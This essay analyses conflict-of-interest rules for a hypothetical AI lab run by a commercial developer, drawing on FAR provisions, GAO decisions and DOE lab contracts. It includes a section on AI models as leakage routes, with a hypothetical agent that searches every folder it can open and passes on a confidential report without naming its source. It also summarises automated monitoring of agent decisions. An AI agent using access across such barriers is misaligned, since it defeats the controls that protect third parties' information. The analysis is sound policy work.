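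The four companies did not stay equal for long. Anthropic refused a follow-up deal for classified networks unless it prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then banned the company's services in March 2026, but a federal judge later overturned the ban. The other three companies signed. OpenAI's amended agreement, dated February 27, provides for its engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which direct operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare. The engineers help staff use OpenAI's system, so much of what they learn would be ordinary supplier experience. But Innolog's analysts were also embedded with their customer, and GAO counted what they learned there as part of IT's unfair advantage. The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies, whose terms may be similar.

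Subpart 9.5 did not apply to these prototype agreements, but information a company gained from them could matter if it later bid for an ordinary contract. A protester would need to connect a particular briefing with a particular purchase. General plans for adopting AI might be too vague for that, but a test dataset that the Pentagon later used to choose between models would be strong evidence.

The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models. The rationale in the contracts is that the companies know what they will build next, which could save the Pentagon from "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. In her view, their forecasts have offered little evidence and have favored risks that suit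 the companies, such as an AI arms race. She wants independent assessors to do the work.

Khlaaf's criticism is mainly about biased judgment, and it seems right that a developer should not be the final judge of its own products. The Pentagon can still ask for a developer's forecast, since officials can treat it as a supplier's opinion. But asking also gives the company information. To forecast which risks matter to the military, the company has to learn what the military is worried about, which is a good guide to what the military will buy.

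### The June 2026 proposal on bid information

On June 23, 2026, the FAR Council proposed a change to Part 3 that would give companies more control over the information they give the government in their bids. According to *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity-Specific Process*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the change concerns markings, the labels companies use to identify parts of a bid as confidential. If an official thinks a marking is unjustified and wants to ignore it, the current rule refers the official to a procedure for technical data delivered under a contract, which may not suit a dispute over a bid.

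The new procedure would have these steps:

1. The agency notifies the company in writing that a marking seems improper.
2. The company gets up to 60 days to justify it. If it does not, the agency may ignore the marking.
3. The contracting officer considers the justification. To reject it, the officer needs the agreement of an official one level higher and must give the company a written decision.
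4. If the company challenges the decision, the agency must keep honoring the marking until the dispute is over.

The procedure would protect what the FAR calls contractor bid or proposal information, which includes costs, labor rates and marked descriptions of a company's proprietary techniques. If Firm B bid to supply a model and described its safeguards in the proposal, the agency could not remove the confidentiality label and pass the description to the Lab without first notifying Firm B and giving it a chance to object. Firm B could lose the protection if it didn't answer the notice.

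The change would do less to protect the information that Firm B gave the Lab for testing. The definition covers only what a company submits to a federal agency as part of a bid or in connection with one. A model that Firm B gave the Lab months before any competition would probably not qualify, and neither would the Lab's test results. Firm B would still depend on its agreement with Firm A to protect both.

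Comments on the proposal were due by July 23, 2026. The FAR Council did not say when it expected to issue final rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*.

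## Firewalls and what they can hold back

In its agreement with Firm B, Firm A would promise not to misuse what the Lab learned. That promise would be easier to keep if the people who build and sell Firm A's models never saw the information. Companies usually try to do this with a firewall, a set of barriers that keeps information in one part of a company from reaching another.

The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would define a firewall in the FAR as "a barrier against the unauthorized flow of information". It lists elements that a firewall may have, including separate organizations and premises, limits on who can enter offices or use computer systems, independent pay systems, and nondisclosure agreements for individuals and companies. None is required, so the Lab's contracting officer would have to decide how many of them Firm A needed.

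### The parts of a firewall

The table describes a fairly complete firewall for the Lab, with illustrative time limits. The proposal's list leaves out the last five parts, most of which would help the government find out whether the other barriers worked.

| Part | Term for the Lab | What it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Named staff | One list names the Lab's staff, and another names everyone who builds, prices or sells Firm A's models. Nobody is on both. | One person testing Firm B's model and then pricing a bid against it |
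| Nondisclosure agreements | Every Lab employee signs one, and so does Firm A. | Employees claiming they did not know that information was confidential |
| Separate premises | Firm A's other employees enter the Lab only with an escort. | Overheard conversations and glimpses of screens |
| Separate networks | The Lab's computers have no connection to Firm A's. | Copied files and folders shared by mistake |
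| Separate reporting lines and pay | The Lab's director decides promotions and bonuses, and Lab staff get no new Firm A stock. | Pressure from sales managers, and rewards for passing information on |
| Access logs | The system records who opens or copies each sensitive file. | Copying that nobody notices |
| Cooling-off periods | Staff who leave the Lab wait 12 months before working on Firm A's models or bids. | Use of fresh test results and buying plans |
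| Training | Staff practice each year on examples from the Lab's own work. | Leaks by people who mean no harm |
| Audit | An outside auditor checks the lists, doors and logs twice a year. | A firewall that exists only on paper |
| Breach reports | Firm A informs the contracting officer within three days of finding a leak. | Firm A keeping a leak quiet while agencies are choosing a supplier |

Separate pay would be harder to arrange than it looks, because an engineer who came from Firm A might already own Firm A stock worth several years' salary. A bonus from the Lab would not change that engineer's interests much unless they sold the stock. The cooling-off period would also need to cover people who resigned from the Lab before joining Firm A, or anyone could avoid it by resigning.

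Every part of a firewall has to be in place before the first confidential file arrives. In the L-3 case over the Air Force's networks, GAO found that the agency had received draft plans for preventing disclosure only after the work they covered was over. By then the subcontractor already had useful non-public information, and a firewall could not undo that.

Under the January 2025 proposal, when Firm A bid for later contracts, it would also state, by submitting its offer, that it had carried out any agreed protective measures and that nobody had breached its firewall. If it could not say so, it would have to check a box and explain. Firm A would not make this statement when it sold an agency an ordinary license, because commercial products are exempt.

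The contracting officer for the later purchase would decide whether the firewall was good enough to let Firm A compete. Firm A could therefore pay for the firewall for years and still lose the right to bid.

### A firewall does not remove the company's interest

A firewall can only stop information from moving, so it can resolve unequal access to information, where the harm comes from the wrong people knowing something. It does much less to fix impaired objectivity, because Firm A would profit from a favorable report on its model even if the Lab and the sales division never communicated. GAO drew the same distinction in the Aetna case.

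The Johnson Controls case over Fort Benning had both problems. A real barrier around Innolog's analysts might have resolved the complaint about its repair data. But GAO also upheld the protest for impaired objectivity, because Innolog's other Army contract would have it make recommendations that could benefit its own side. Separating the analysts from the bid writers would not have changed who gained from those recommendations. GAO does accept reasonable remedies, including the Army's later plan for that contract.

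GAO's *C2C Solutions, Inc.* (2010) concerned audit and anti-fraud work for the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the federal health insurance programs. CMS awarded the work in two regions to AdvanceMed and accepted its plan for mitigating impaired objectivity. C2C protested that the plan was inadequate. GAO upheld the protest because CMS had not reasonably considered the plan. The decision therefore does not rule out a plan that an agency has examined properly, but an agency that approved a firewall at the Lab would have to explain how it expected the Lab's judgments to remain objective.

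In the recent Castro case, a company called CME was providing procurement support to the contracting officer who would choose the winner of the disputed contract. According to Ward & Berry, the agency had set up a firewall to keep CME's support worker out of that purchase and away from confidential information about it. GAO still agreed with the protester, because the agency had not adequately investigated or documented the possible effect on CME's objectivity.

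Firm A could reply that a good firewall does more than block information. If the Lab's testers get their pay and promotions from the Lab, and nobody in sales can influence them, they have little personal reason to favor Firm A. The January 2025 proposal supports part of this argument. It would let officers use barriers to keep corporate officials with a direct interest in an affiliate's performance from influencing the work, and it says these barriers may reduce the risk of bias. It also says that a firewall meant to limit information sharing may not be enough when the conflict involves an affiliate.

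The argument seems right about individual testers, but it leaves out the people who choose and fund them. In the Aetna case, the pay of Lewin-VHI's evaluators also did not depend on the result, and GAO still found a conflict.

A firewall might help a little with biased ground rules if it also blocked information from Firm A to the Lab. An engineer who doesn't know what Firm A's next model will do cannot design a test around it. But if most of the Lab's engineers came from Firm A, they would bring years of knowledge about its designs.

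The proposal describes these barriers as resource intensive. Under the proposal, officers would use them only where letting an affiliate compete benefits the government, for example by increasing competition in a narrow industry, and would otherwise bar the company from the later contract. Firm A would have a reasonable claim to the exception, since barring it would leave only Firms B and C.

### Files and knowledge

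The firewall would work best for model weights and datasets. They are large, they sit on known computers, and the Lab can record every attempt to copy them. A trillion-parameter model takes up a terabyte at one byte per parameter. If the Lab's only outgoing connection carried one megabyte a second, sending out Firm B's weights would take more than 11 days at full capacity, which a network monitor should notice. If someone did copy the file, an investigator could look for it and have it deleted.

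What a researcher learns is much harder to contain. In the earlier example, the Lab spends $120 million trying three training methods and finds that only the third works. Suppose a researcher from that project moves to Firm A's model team and takes no files. At her first planning meeting, a colleague suggests the first method and she advises against it. She doesn't mention the Lab, and may not think of her advice as the Lab's information. Her advice saves Firm A $40 million, but access logs won't record it.

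A cooling-off period helps when information goes out of date quickly. If Firm B replaces its model every six months, a year-old list of that model's weaknesses is of little use, as is last year's budget, but a lesson about training may stay useful for several years. The government could require a longer wait, but researchers would then be less willing to join the Lab, because their field might change a lot before they could return to it. A 12-month wait would probably protect most bids and test results, but not the Lab's most valuable research.

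Senior executives are an even bigger problem. Suppose Firm A's chief executive oversees both the Lab and the company's own models. On Monday the Lab asks for approval to repeat a training run with the third method at five times the size. On Thursday the model team presents its budget, and the chief executive moves money from the first method to the third. The information crossed the firewall because the same person made both decisions, even though nobody sent a file or broke a nondisclosure agreement.

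Firm A could have the Lab report only total costs, staffing, safety and legal problems to the parent company, and have a separate board approve the Lab's research. The parent would then know less about a lab it was responsible for, so the government would have to supervise the research more closely.

### AI models as a route across the firewall

Staff lists, nondisclosure agreements and cooling-off periods are all designed for work done by people, but models now do much of the work at AI companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes ways to track the models' share. The company estimated that its model Claude led about 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

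A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the estimate. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how much of each type of task AI was doing, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from general instructions while people supervised. The share of work it led rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work entirely on its own.

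If the Lab worked the same way, models would lead about a quarter of its research, and none would appear on a list of named staff. The proposed definition of a firewall is broad enough to include models, since it covers any unauthorized flow of information and includes limits on computer systems. But Firm A's contract would need specific terms, because a model can carry information in ways that a person cannot.

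Information about Firm B could spread furthest through training data. Suppose the Lab's staff use Firm A's ordinary online service to work out why Firm B's model resists certain attacks. If Firm A trains its next model on those conversations, that model's weights may encode what the staff learned. Anyone at Firm A could then retrieve this information by asking the model the right question, even if the conversations had been deleted.

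The contract could require the Lab to use a separate copy of the model on government computers, much as Los Alamos runs OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer. It could also forbid Firm A to train on anything from the Lab, including staff ratings of a model's answers and text the Lab's models wrote. An auditor could check compliance by planting invented facts in the Lab's documents and asking each new Firm A model about them. A correct answer would be strong evidence of a leak, but models do not reliably repeat what they have learned, so a wrong answer would be only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

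Stored memory is a smaller route but easy to overlook. Some AI assistants keep notes from one session to the next. If a Lab tester transfers to Firm A after the cooling-off period and keeps the same account, the assistant may still have notes on how Firm B's model failed a year earlier, and could supply details the tester has forgotten. The rule is that accounts and their memory belong to the Lab and stay there when the employee leaves.

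Prompts and logs can reveal sensitive information even if nobody trains a model on them. A prompt asking for 500 test questions about submarine maintenance suggests what a customer wants to buy. Firm A's support engineers might see it while fixing a fault, and its security staff might see it while looking for misuse. A Lab employee might write a very good set of prompts for testing safeguards and share it with a friend on the model team as a handy tool. The contract should keep the logs on the Lab's network, require the Lab's approval each time a Firm A engineer needs to read one, and treat sets of prompts as Lab documents that need review before release.

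The last route is an agent, a model that carries out tasks with access to files and other software. Suppose Firm A uses one agent to help plan research across the whole company. A manager asks it for the best way to train the next model. The agent searches every folder it can open, finds the Lab's report on the three methods and recommends the third. The manager sees the recommendation but not its source. To prevent this, the contract could limit each agent's access to one side, even if the person using it has wider permissions. Agents on different sides should exchange messages only through a channel that a Lab employee reviews.

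Somebody would have to check that these rules worked across an enormous volume of activity. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, of which its monitoring system had blocked roughly one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. Those systems screen for dangerous actions, but a leak may look like ordinary office work. The Lab's auditor would need software to search for traces of Firm B's information, preferably without relying on Firm A's own models.

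### The dispute over a CRISPR-like discovery

A dispute in autumn 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether a model has carried information across a barrier. On September 23, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the discovery of a system in the DNA of viruses. Its repeats resemble part of CRISPR, a bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. About 950 Claude agents had searched for 21 hours, and the company said its scientists gave them only high-level direction. The system's function was unknown.

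Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had shared its research with Claude and that the discovery attributed to Claude matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. The team had studied the system for four years and had not yet published its findings. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre kept dissertation drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", but he did not accuse Anthropic of taking the work deliberately and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that existing knowledge and human guidance played a larger part than the company suggested.

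Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system. It also said that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its molecular biology team had no access to such records, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's report *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*. If both statements are correct, Claude was not trained on Mestre's conversations and the team's biologists did not read them.

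Both barriers matter because, according to Anthropic's announcement, a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments. Stopping the team's members from reading users' conversations would not be enough, because the conversations could also reach them through the model they train.

In the company's paper, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues offer some evidence that the agents found the pattern themselves. They report that session transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognizing the unusual repeats, and they link this behavior to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. Independent discovery is therefore quite plausible, especially as two groups studying the same enzymes could easily notice the same pattern. But the transcripts don't show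 everything that shaped the model before those sessions.

Human guidance, which Mestre suspects, would be another route. The research team chose this family of enzymes as its test case, and four of its six members are senior molecular biologists, as Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas pointed out. Choosing a promising place to look is an ordinary scientific skill, and nothing public suggests that the choice came from Mestre's files.

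An outsider could check some of the claims more easily than others.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it | Who controls the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mestre's team found the system first | Dated drafts and analyses | Mestre and his colleagues |
| The agents noticed the pattern in the DNA | Complete session transcripts | Anthropic |
| Claude had not trained on users' input | Records of the training data | Anthropic |
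| The biology team could not read users' conversations | Access permissions and logs | Anthropic |

Repeating the search with the same model would not settle the matter, because the model would retain anything it had learned in training. Anthropic's existing arrangements for outside researchers would not settle it either. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three groups studied aggregate usage data that the company collected for them, but aggregate data cannot show what happened to one biologist's drafts. Anthropic also plans to host independent evaluators with access to internal systems and data comparable to its own risk assessment teams' access. They could probably check the training records and permissions if the company included this in their work.

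Firm B could end up in Mestre's position if it gave the Lab a description of an unreleased safeguard and Firm A launched something very similar eight months later. Firm A might have invented it independently, but all the records that could prove this would be on Firm A's computers. As in the Johnson Controls case, Firm B could win a protest without proving a leak, so Firm A would have a strong reason to show that its barriers worked. Its evidence would be much more convincing if the Lab contract had required Firm A, from the first day, to give the government copies of its access logs and a list of the data used to train each model.

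## Limits between a lab and its operator's parent company

Under the FAR, Firm A and the contracting officer would have to decide for themselves how far to separate the Lab from the rest of the company. The Department of Energy (DOE) has a rule on this for the labs it sponsors, Section 970.0905 of *Part 970—DOE Management and Operating Contracts*. It is the federal rule closest to the invented case because it deals with a company that runs a government facility and has a parent with other business.

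The conflict clause in a lab contract must be "substantially similar" to DOE's model clause, 952.209-72, and the contracting officer must add "appropriate restraints" on relations between the people who run the site and the operator's parent and affiliates. The restraints have to cover:

- personnel access to the facility;
- the technical transfer of information from the facility;
- other advantages that come from performing the contract.

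The rule leaves the content of these restraints to the officer, who could restrict access by requiring escorts for Firm A's staff when they visit the Lab or by banning all visits. The list mainly covers what a parent could get out of a lab. It does not mention pressure from a parent on the lab, such as telling it which research to favor, though the officer could add a term on that.

### The model clause

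The clause appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 952—Solicitation Provisions and Contract Clauses*. DOE reissued it in May 2026 to match the overhauled Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) but did not change its substance. The clause treats a contractor and its affiliates as one entity, so Firm A could not avoid it by running the Lab through a subsidiary.

After the contract ends, the operator may not take part in DOE contracts that "stem directly" from its work at the lab. The officer decides how many years this ban lasts. Three to five years is appropriate for most advisory contracts, according to the Department of Energy's *Part 909-Contractor Qualifications* (2026), which gives no figure for labs. The ban covers only DOE's own contracts, so if the Lab helped the Defense Department plan a purchase, this part of the clause would not stop Firm A from bidding.

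The operator also may not do advisory work on its own products without a written order from the contracting officer. Testing a model for DOE probably counts as advisory work, so the Lab would need an order to test Firm A's models. It could test Firm B's and Firm C's models without an order, because the clause restricts work on another company's products only if the operator helped develop or market them. Without an order, the Lab's report to DOE would cover only Firm A's two competitors.

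Under a third ban, an operator that writes a complete or nearly complete specification or work statement may not take part in any contract based on that document. The ban has no time limit, but it is narrower than section 9.505-2 of the FAR, which can also cover a company that only helped with a work statement.

An exception removes much of the effect on Firm A. These provisions don't prevent the operator from selling the government "its standard and commercial items". Firm A's ordinary model is probably such an item, so the bans would mostly affect custom versions. The exception makes sense for Honeywell, which shouldn't have to stop selling thermostats to agencies just because it runs Sandia. But the Lab would give advice about Firm A's standard product.

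An agency buying an AI model could still exclude Firm A under the FAR. The officer who wrote the Lab contract could also narrow the exception, since section 970.0905 requires a clause that suits that lab's work. Firm A would probably object that a clause without the exception was no longer "substantially similar" to the model clause.

The terms on information are stricter. Without written approval, the operator may not use non-public information from its work, such as DOE's plans and unreleased data, for "any private purpose". Unlike Subpart 9.5, this would stop Firm A from using the Lab's information to win a bank as a customer. The operator also may not compete for DOE work based on such information. That ban ends no later than six months after the contract does, even if the information is still not public, but the ban on private use has no end date.

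The clause forbids the contractor to release non-public information, but it defines the contractor so broadly that the Lab's operator and Firm A may count as one contractor. If they do, passing a file from one to the other may not be a release. This may be part of the reason section 970.0905 requires separate restraints on dealings with the parent.

The contracting officer can waive any of these restrictions in writing if that is in the government's best interests. Only a more senior official can waive the FAR's own conflict rules.

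For lab contracts, DOE adds a paragraph on subcontractors called Alternate I. Before hiring a company for sizable advisory work, the operator must obtain a disclosure of that company's interests and decide in writing whether they create a significant conflict. The operator must then resolve any such conflict to its own satisfaction, and it needs DOE's approval only if it cannot avoid or neutralize it. If the Lab hired Firm A as an adviser, the operator, a Firm A subsidiary, would be judging its own parent's conflict. The officer should reserve that decision for DOE.

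### Buying from an affiliate

A DOE lab may buy from its parent company. The Department of Energy's *970.4402-3 Purchasing from contractor-affiliated sources* allows it on four conditions:

1. The lab's purchasing office is independent of the affiliate that wants to sell.
2. The terms are the same as they would be for an outside company.
3. The lab follows procedures, approved by the contracting officer, that allow effective competition.
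4. The contract is legally enforceable if the two are separate corporations.

The lab can buy technical services from the affiliate without competition if the affiliate has special expertise and the lab documents the reason. A frontier developer could claim special expertise in nearly everything an AI lab does, so the lab could come to use this exception routinely.

The rule distinguishes supplies and services that a lab needs from the contract work itself. A lab that wants an affiliate to do part of the contract work must get DOE's authorization. If that work was a factor in setting the operator's fee, DOE would normally either require the affiliate to forgo any profit or reduce the operator's fee. Otherwise the same group of companies would profit twice from the same work.

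### Sandia under Honeywell

National Technology & Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS), which Honeywell wholly owns, runs Sandia National Laboratories, where the nonnuclear parts of US nuclear weapons are designed and tested. The terms of *Contract No. DE-NA0003525* (2023), issued by NNSA, the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, show how the department separates a lab from a commercial parent. The terms described here date from March 2023, and some may have changed, since NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories* page lists changes to the contract as late as February 2026.

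NTESS's sole purpose must be to run Sandia, and it must keep its own policies and procedures. Its parent, Honeywell, and Honeywell's affiliates must themselves comply with a conflict plan that NNSA has approved, and any departure from the plan needs written permission in advance. NTESS reports on its conflicts every December and must notify NNSA of new ones as soon as it knows the facts.

The contract also protects other companies' secrets. NTESS must sign an agreement with each company that gives it confidential information and send NNSA a copy. Employees promise to discuss the information only with government representatives and with people in the contractor's organization who are directly concerned with the contract. A similar promise at the Lab would keep Firm B's test results from Firm A's sales staff if the contract defined the "contractor" as the Lab's operator alone.

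In other respects the two companies remain close. Honeywell guarantees NTESS's performance, as DOE requires when the operator is a new company with few resources of its own. Honeywell therefore has good reason to watch the lab, since it may have to pay for the lab's failures. The contract encourages NTESS to work with Honeywell on assessing performance, and lets it adopt Honeywell's computer systems if a later operator could easily take over the data.

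They also shared a senior executive. In the March 2023 version, the chair of NTESS's board was also president of a Honeywell Aerospace business that makes mechanical systems and components. This meant NNSA could call someone with authority when things went wrong. Under the same arrangement, the head of Firm A's model business could chair the Lab's board. Section 970.0905 does not forbid this, so the officer would have to prohibit it.

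Honeywell's most serious conflict at Sandia seems to involve the Kansas City plant, another government site, which its subsidiary Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies runs. The plant makes many of the parts Sandia designs, so a design decision at Sandia can affect a sister company's work. NTESS's *Fiscal Year 2019 Organizational Conflicts of Interest Disclosure Update Statement* (2019) records that NNSA conditionally approved a plan for this conflict on June 7, 2019, more than two years after NTESS took over the lab.

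Under the plan, NTESS changed its engineering authorization system to record a clear technical or program justification for each authorization, and it trained the affected staff. The plan did not try to keep the designers and the manufacturer apart, which would have been impractical. While carrying out the plan, NTESS hired Northrop Grumman as an independent reviewer of weapon design documents. Northrop was independent of Honeywell, but it had a stake in the lab contract as one of NTESS's main subcontractors at Sandia.

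The same disclosure lists 74 conflict reviews during the year, including 14 for Honeywell and its sites, 15 for Northrop, and a few others that involved several companies. Conflicts with a parent are evidently routine even at a lab whose work overlaps with only part of the parent's business. Firm A's business would overlap with most of the Lab's work, so the number of reviews could be far higher.

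### University and nonprofit labs

University-run labs have the same standard clause. Iowa State University's contract with the Department of Energy to run Ames Laboratory included 952.209-72 with Alternate I in a version archived in 2012. Section 970.0905 requires a similar clause for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory because the University of California runs it under a management and operating contract. Universities and companies differ in what they do outside the lab. A university may want research grants for its campuses or royalties from its patents, but it has no sales division trying to sell agencies a product that the lab evaluates.

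The University of California's *Supplies or Services and Prices/Costs*, part of Berkeley's contract, nevertheless bars DOE from reimbursing any profit that an affiliate of the operating team makes as a supplier or subcontractor, unless the contracting officer approves it. DOE's general purchasing rule does not ban such profit on ordinary supplies. A term like Berkeley's would probably matter more at the Lab, where the affiliate would be a company with a lot to sell.

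DOE also has separate patent clauses for nonprofits and large companies that operate its labs. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, a university or other nonprofit can usually keep ownership of what its staff invent with federal money. A large company generally needs the department to waive the government's claim first. Such waivers are not rare, and many patents on Sandia's inventions belong to its operator, NTESS. In either case, the government normally keeps the right to use the inventions for its own purposes.

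### General Electric, Westinghouse and the naval reactor labs

The closest precedent for Firm A comes from nuclear power. General Electric (GE) began running the Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory for the government in 1946, and Westinghouse began running the Bettis laboratory in 1949. Both labs designed reactors for Navy ships, and both companies later sold reactors to electric utilities.

At first there was no commercial market for reactors, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept them in government hands. A new act opened the business to private companies in 1954, when GE and Westinghouse already had years of experience at public expense. In February 1954, President Eisenhower warned Congress that the few companies with access to the program as government contractors might build a patent monopoly and shut out everyone else.

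Congress responded by letting the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of DOE, require owners of important nuclear patents to license them to other companies for a reasonable royalty. The commission owned inventions that came out of its contracts unless it gave up its claim. Secrecy rules restricted what the companies could reuse from naval work. The companies also set up separate departments for commercial reactors, and GE put its in San Jose, California, across the country from Knolls.

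These limits did not keep the technology out of Westinghouse's commercial business, and the government did not really want them to. Bettis designed the pressurized water reactor for the submarine *Nautilus* and a larger one for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which started up in December 1957. The government published much about Shippingport so that the whole industry could learn from it, but Westinghouse employed the people who had designed the reactor. The company soon supplied another for the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts, and pressurized water reactors became the most common type in the world.

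GE seems to have gained less from Knolls. The lab's first submarine reactor used liquid sodium as a coolant, and the Navy soon abandoned that approach. GE sold boiling water reactors, which drew more on experiments at Argonne National Laboratory.

Both arrangements lasted more than 40 years and ended because the companies changed their businesses. GE sold its aerospace division to Martin Marietta in 1993, and the Knolls contract went with it. Westinghouse was breaking up its industrial operations in the late 1990s, and a Bechtel company had replaced it at Bettis by 1999.

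Firm A could cite this history as proof that the government can let a commercial developer run a lab for decades and get excellent work from it. The history also suggests that open publication and compulsory licenses do not fully remove an operator's head start, because competitors get the documents but not the experienced staff.

Knolls and Bettis are a weaker precedent for the Lab's advisory work. They mainly designed reactors for one customer, the Navy, and Admiral Hyman Rickover's government staff kept close control of the technical decisions. The commercial customers of the companies that ran them were mostly utilities. The Lab, however, would judge the products of Firm A's competitors for agencies that all three firms wanted to sell to.

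### Using Firm A's models at the Lab

DOE's rule on affiliates would let the Lab buy access to Firm A's models if it met the four conditions. The Lab would have to give Firms B and C a fair chance, and its purchasing staff could not report to Firm A's sales managers. The engineers who described the Lab's needs might still favor the model they knew best.

The harder question is whether a model is a supply or does the contract work itself. A model that formats reports is clearly a supply. But if Firm A's models plan experiments, write the code and analyze the results, the Lab is in effect paying its parent to do part of the research. The rule on contract work would seem to apply, and Firm A would normally have to give up either its profit on the models or part of its fee. But the rule's wording suits work that an affiliate's employees do, so Firm A could argue that a model is a tool, like a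 microscope.

If the Lab spent $80 million a year on Firm A's models and half of that was profit, the answer would determine whether Firm A earned $40 million a year on top of its fee for running the Lab. The contracting officer could settle the matter in advance with a contract term like Berkeley's, which would disallow the profit whatever the model was doing.

Firm A might instead offer the Lab its models for free. The rule covers purchases, so it might not apply to a gift. The Lab's staff would build their software around Firm A's models, and Firm A would learn how a government lab uses them. Both results look like the "other advantages" that section 970.0905 directs the officer to restrain. A sensible contract term would treat free access as a purchase and require the Lab to consider the same offer from Firms B and C.

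### Sharing computers and staff

The Lab could rent Firm A's computers under the same four conditions, but the purchasing rule does not address what Firm A might see on those computers. If the Lab tested Firm B's model on them, Firm A's technicians might be able to copy the model. The restraint on technical transfer of information has to cover this risk, but the officer would need to write the details. The simplest term would keep all work on competitors' models on government computers.

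Firm A might also want to use the Lab's computers, perhaps overnight when they would otherwise be idle. Free computing time would be an advantage of running the Lab, so the contract must restrict it. The officer could ban this use or charge Firm A the market price. If the Lab sold spare time, it should offer it to all three firms on the same terms.

If the Lab borrowed an engineer from Firm A, the engineer would be doing the Lab's contract work, so the Lab would need DOE's authorization, and Firm A normally could not profit from the loan. The restraint on personnel access would also apply, but DOE's text does not specify how long a loan may last or which projects are off limits. A three-month loan to repair a computer cluster seems harmless, but a loan to the team testing Firm B's model would give Firm A's engineer an inside view of a competitor, and the contract should forbid it.

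DOE does not generally prohibit a lab's employees from taking outside jobs, but it prohibits any that would "appear to create a conflict-of-interest situation". An evening job on Firm A's model team surely would. At Sandia, the 2019 reviews included two extended assignments away from the lab, one of them involving Honeywell, so NTESS treats even individual moves as possible conflicts.

### Licensing the Lab's results to Firm A

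Under the model clause, an operator may use technical data for its own private purposes if it first produced the data under the contract. The use must comply with the ban on private use of non-public information and with the contract's terms on patents, data rights and security.

How much this permits is unclear. On a strict reading, Firm A could use the Lab's results only after they became public, when anyone else could generally use them too, so the permission would be worth very little. But Firm A could argue that the ban covers only information it received from the government, not results the Lab produced itself. On that reading, Firm A could take an unpublished training method from the Lab and use it immediately in its commercial models. The officer would have to specify in the contract which reading applies.

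The strict reading seems better for the Lab, because it would remove most of Firm A's reason to steer research toward its own needs or to delay publication. If a useful method had to stay secret for security reasons, the government could still license it to all three firms under secrecy agreements.

If the operator owned an invention, it could be negotiating a license with its own parent. For example, it might give Firm A an exclusive license, for $1 million, to the training method that the Lab spent $120 million to find. DOE's technology transfer clause, as in Fermilab's *Prime Contract*, requires conflict procedures that provide some protection. The Lab's procedures should bar anyone who answers to Firm A from deciding on the license, and rule out an exclusive license to Firm A unless DOE agrees.

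### Labs outside DOE's rule

Section 970.0905 covers only contracts that the Department of Energy (DOE) has designated as management and operating contracts. If DOE hired Firm A to run the Lab under another type of contract, that contract would still need the model clause and Alternate I, according to DOE's May 2026 text. It would not automatically need the restraints on dealings with the parent.

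These rules would not bind a sponsor outside DOE. If another department copied them, Sandia's contract would be a better model than the standard clause, because Sandia's names the parent and affiliates as parties that must follow the conflict plan.

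## Mitigation plans and the alternatives to them

The conflict plan that Honeywell must follow at Sandia is a mitigation plan, which is a company's written plan for reducing a conflict while it performs the contract. The government must approve the plan. An agency can also choose a stronger remedy, such as excluding the company, or a weaker one, such as a waiver. The table lists the remedies from strongest to weakest, based on Subpart 9.5 and the January 2025 proposal.

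| Remedy | Who decides | Conflicts it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding the company | Contracting officer, after the company has had a chance to respond | All three |
| Selling the conflicting business | The company | All three, though the seller keeps what it has already learned |
| Limitation on future contracting | Contracting officer, with a superior's approval | Biased ground rules and unequal access; impaired objectivity if it comes from the hope of later work |
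| Giving conflicted tasks to someone else | The company proposes and the contracting officer approves | All three, for the tasks that move |
| Firewall | The company proposes and the contracting officer approves | Mainly unequal access |
| Government review of the work | The agency | Impaired objectivity and biased ground rules, if officials can really check the work |
| Accepting the risk (January 2025 proposal only) | Contracting officer | Impaired objectivity only |
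| Waiver | Agency head or a senior delegate | All three, but the conflict remains |

Agencies can combine mitigation methods. One plan might move some tasks to another company, put a firewall around others and leave officials to review the rest.

### Excluding the company

Excluding a company removes the conflict, but the government also loses the company's skills. The January 2025 proposal in the Federal Register would therefore require contracting officers who exclude a bidder for impaired objectivity to state in writing that less restrictive remedies would not protect the government well enough.

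Officers would have less choice about an unfair competitive advantage. They would have to exclude a bidder that had unequal access to information if no mitigation could protect the competition. The proposal also says exclusion may be the only suitable remedy for a company that helped plan the purchase, presumably because a firewall cannot undo advice the agency has already used.

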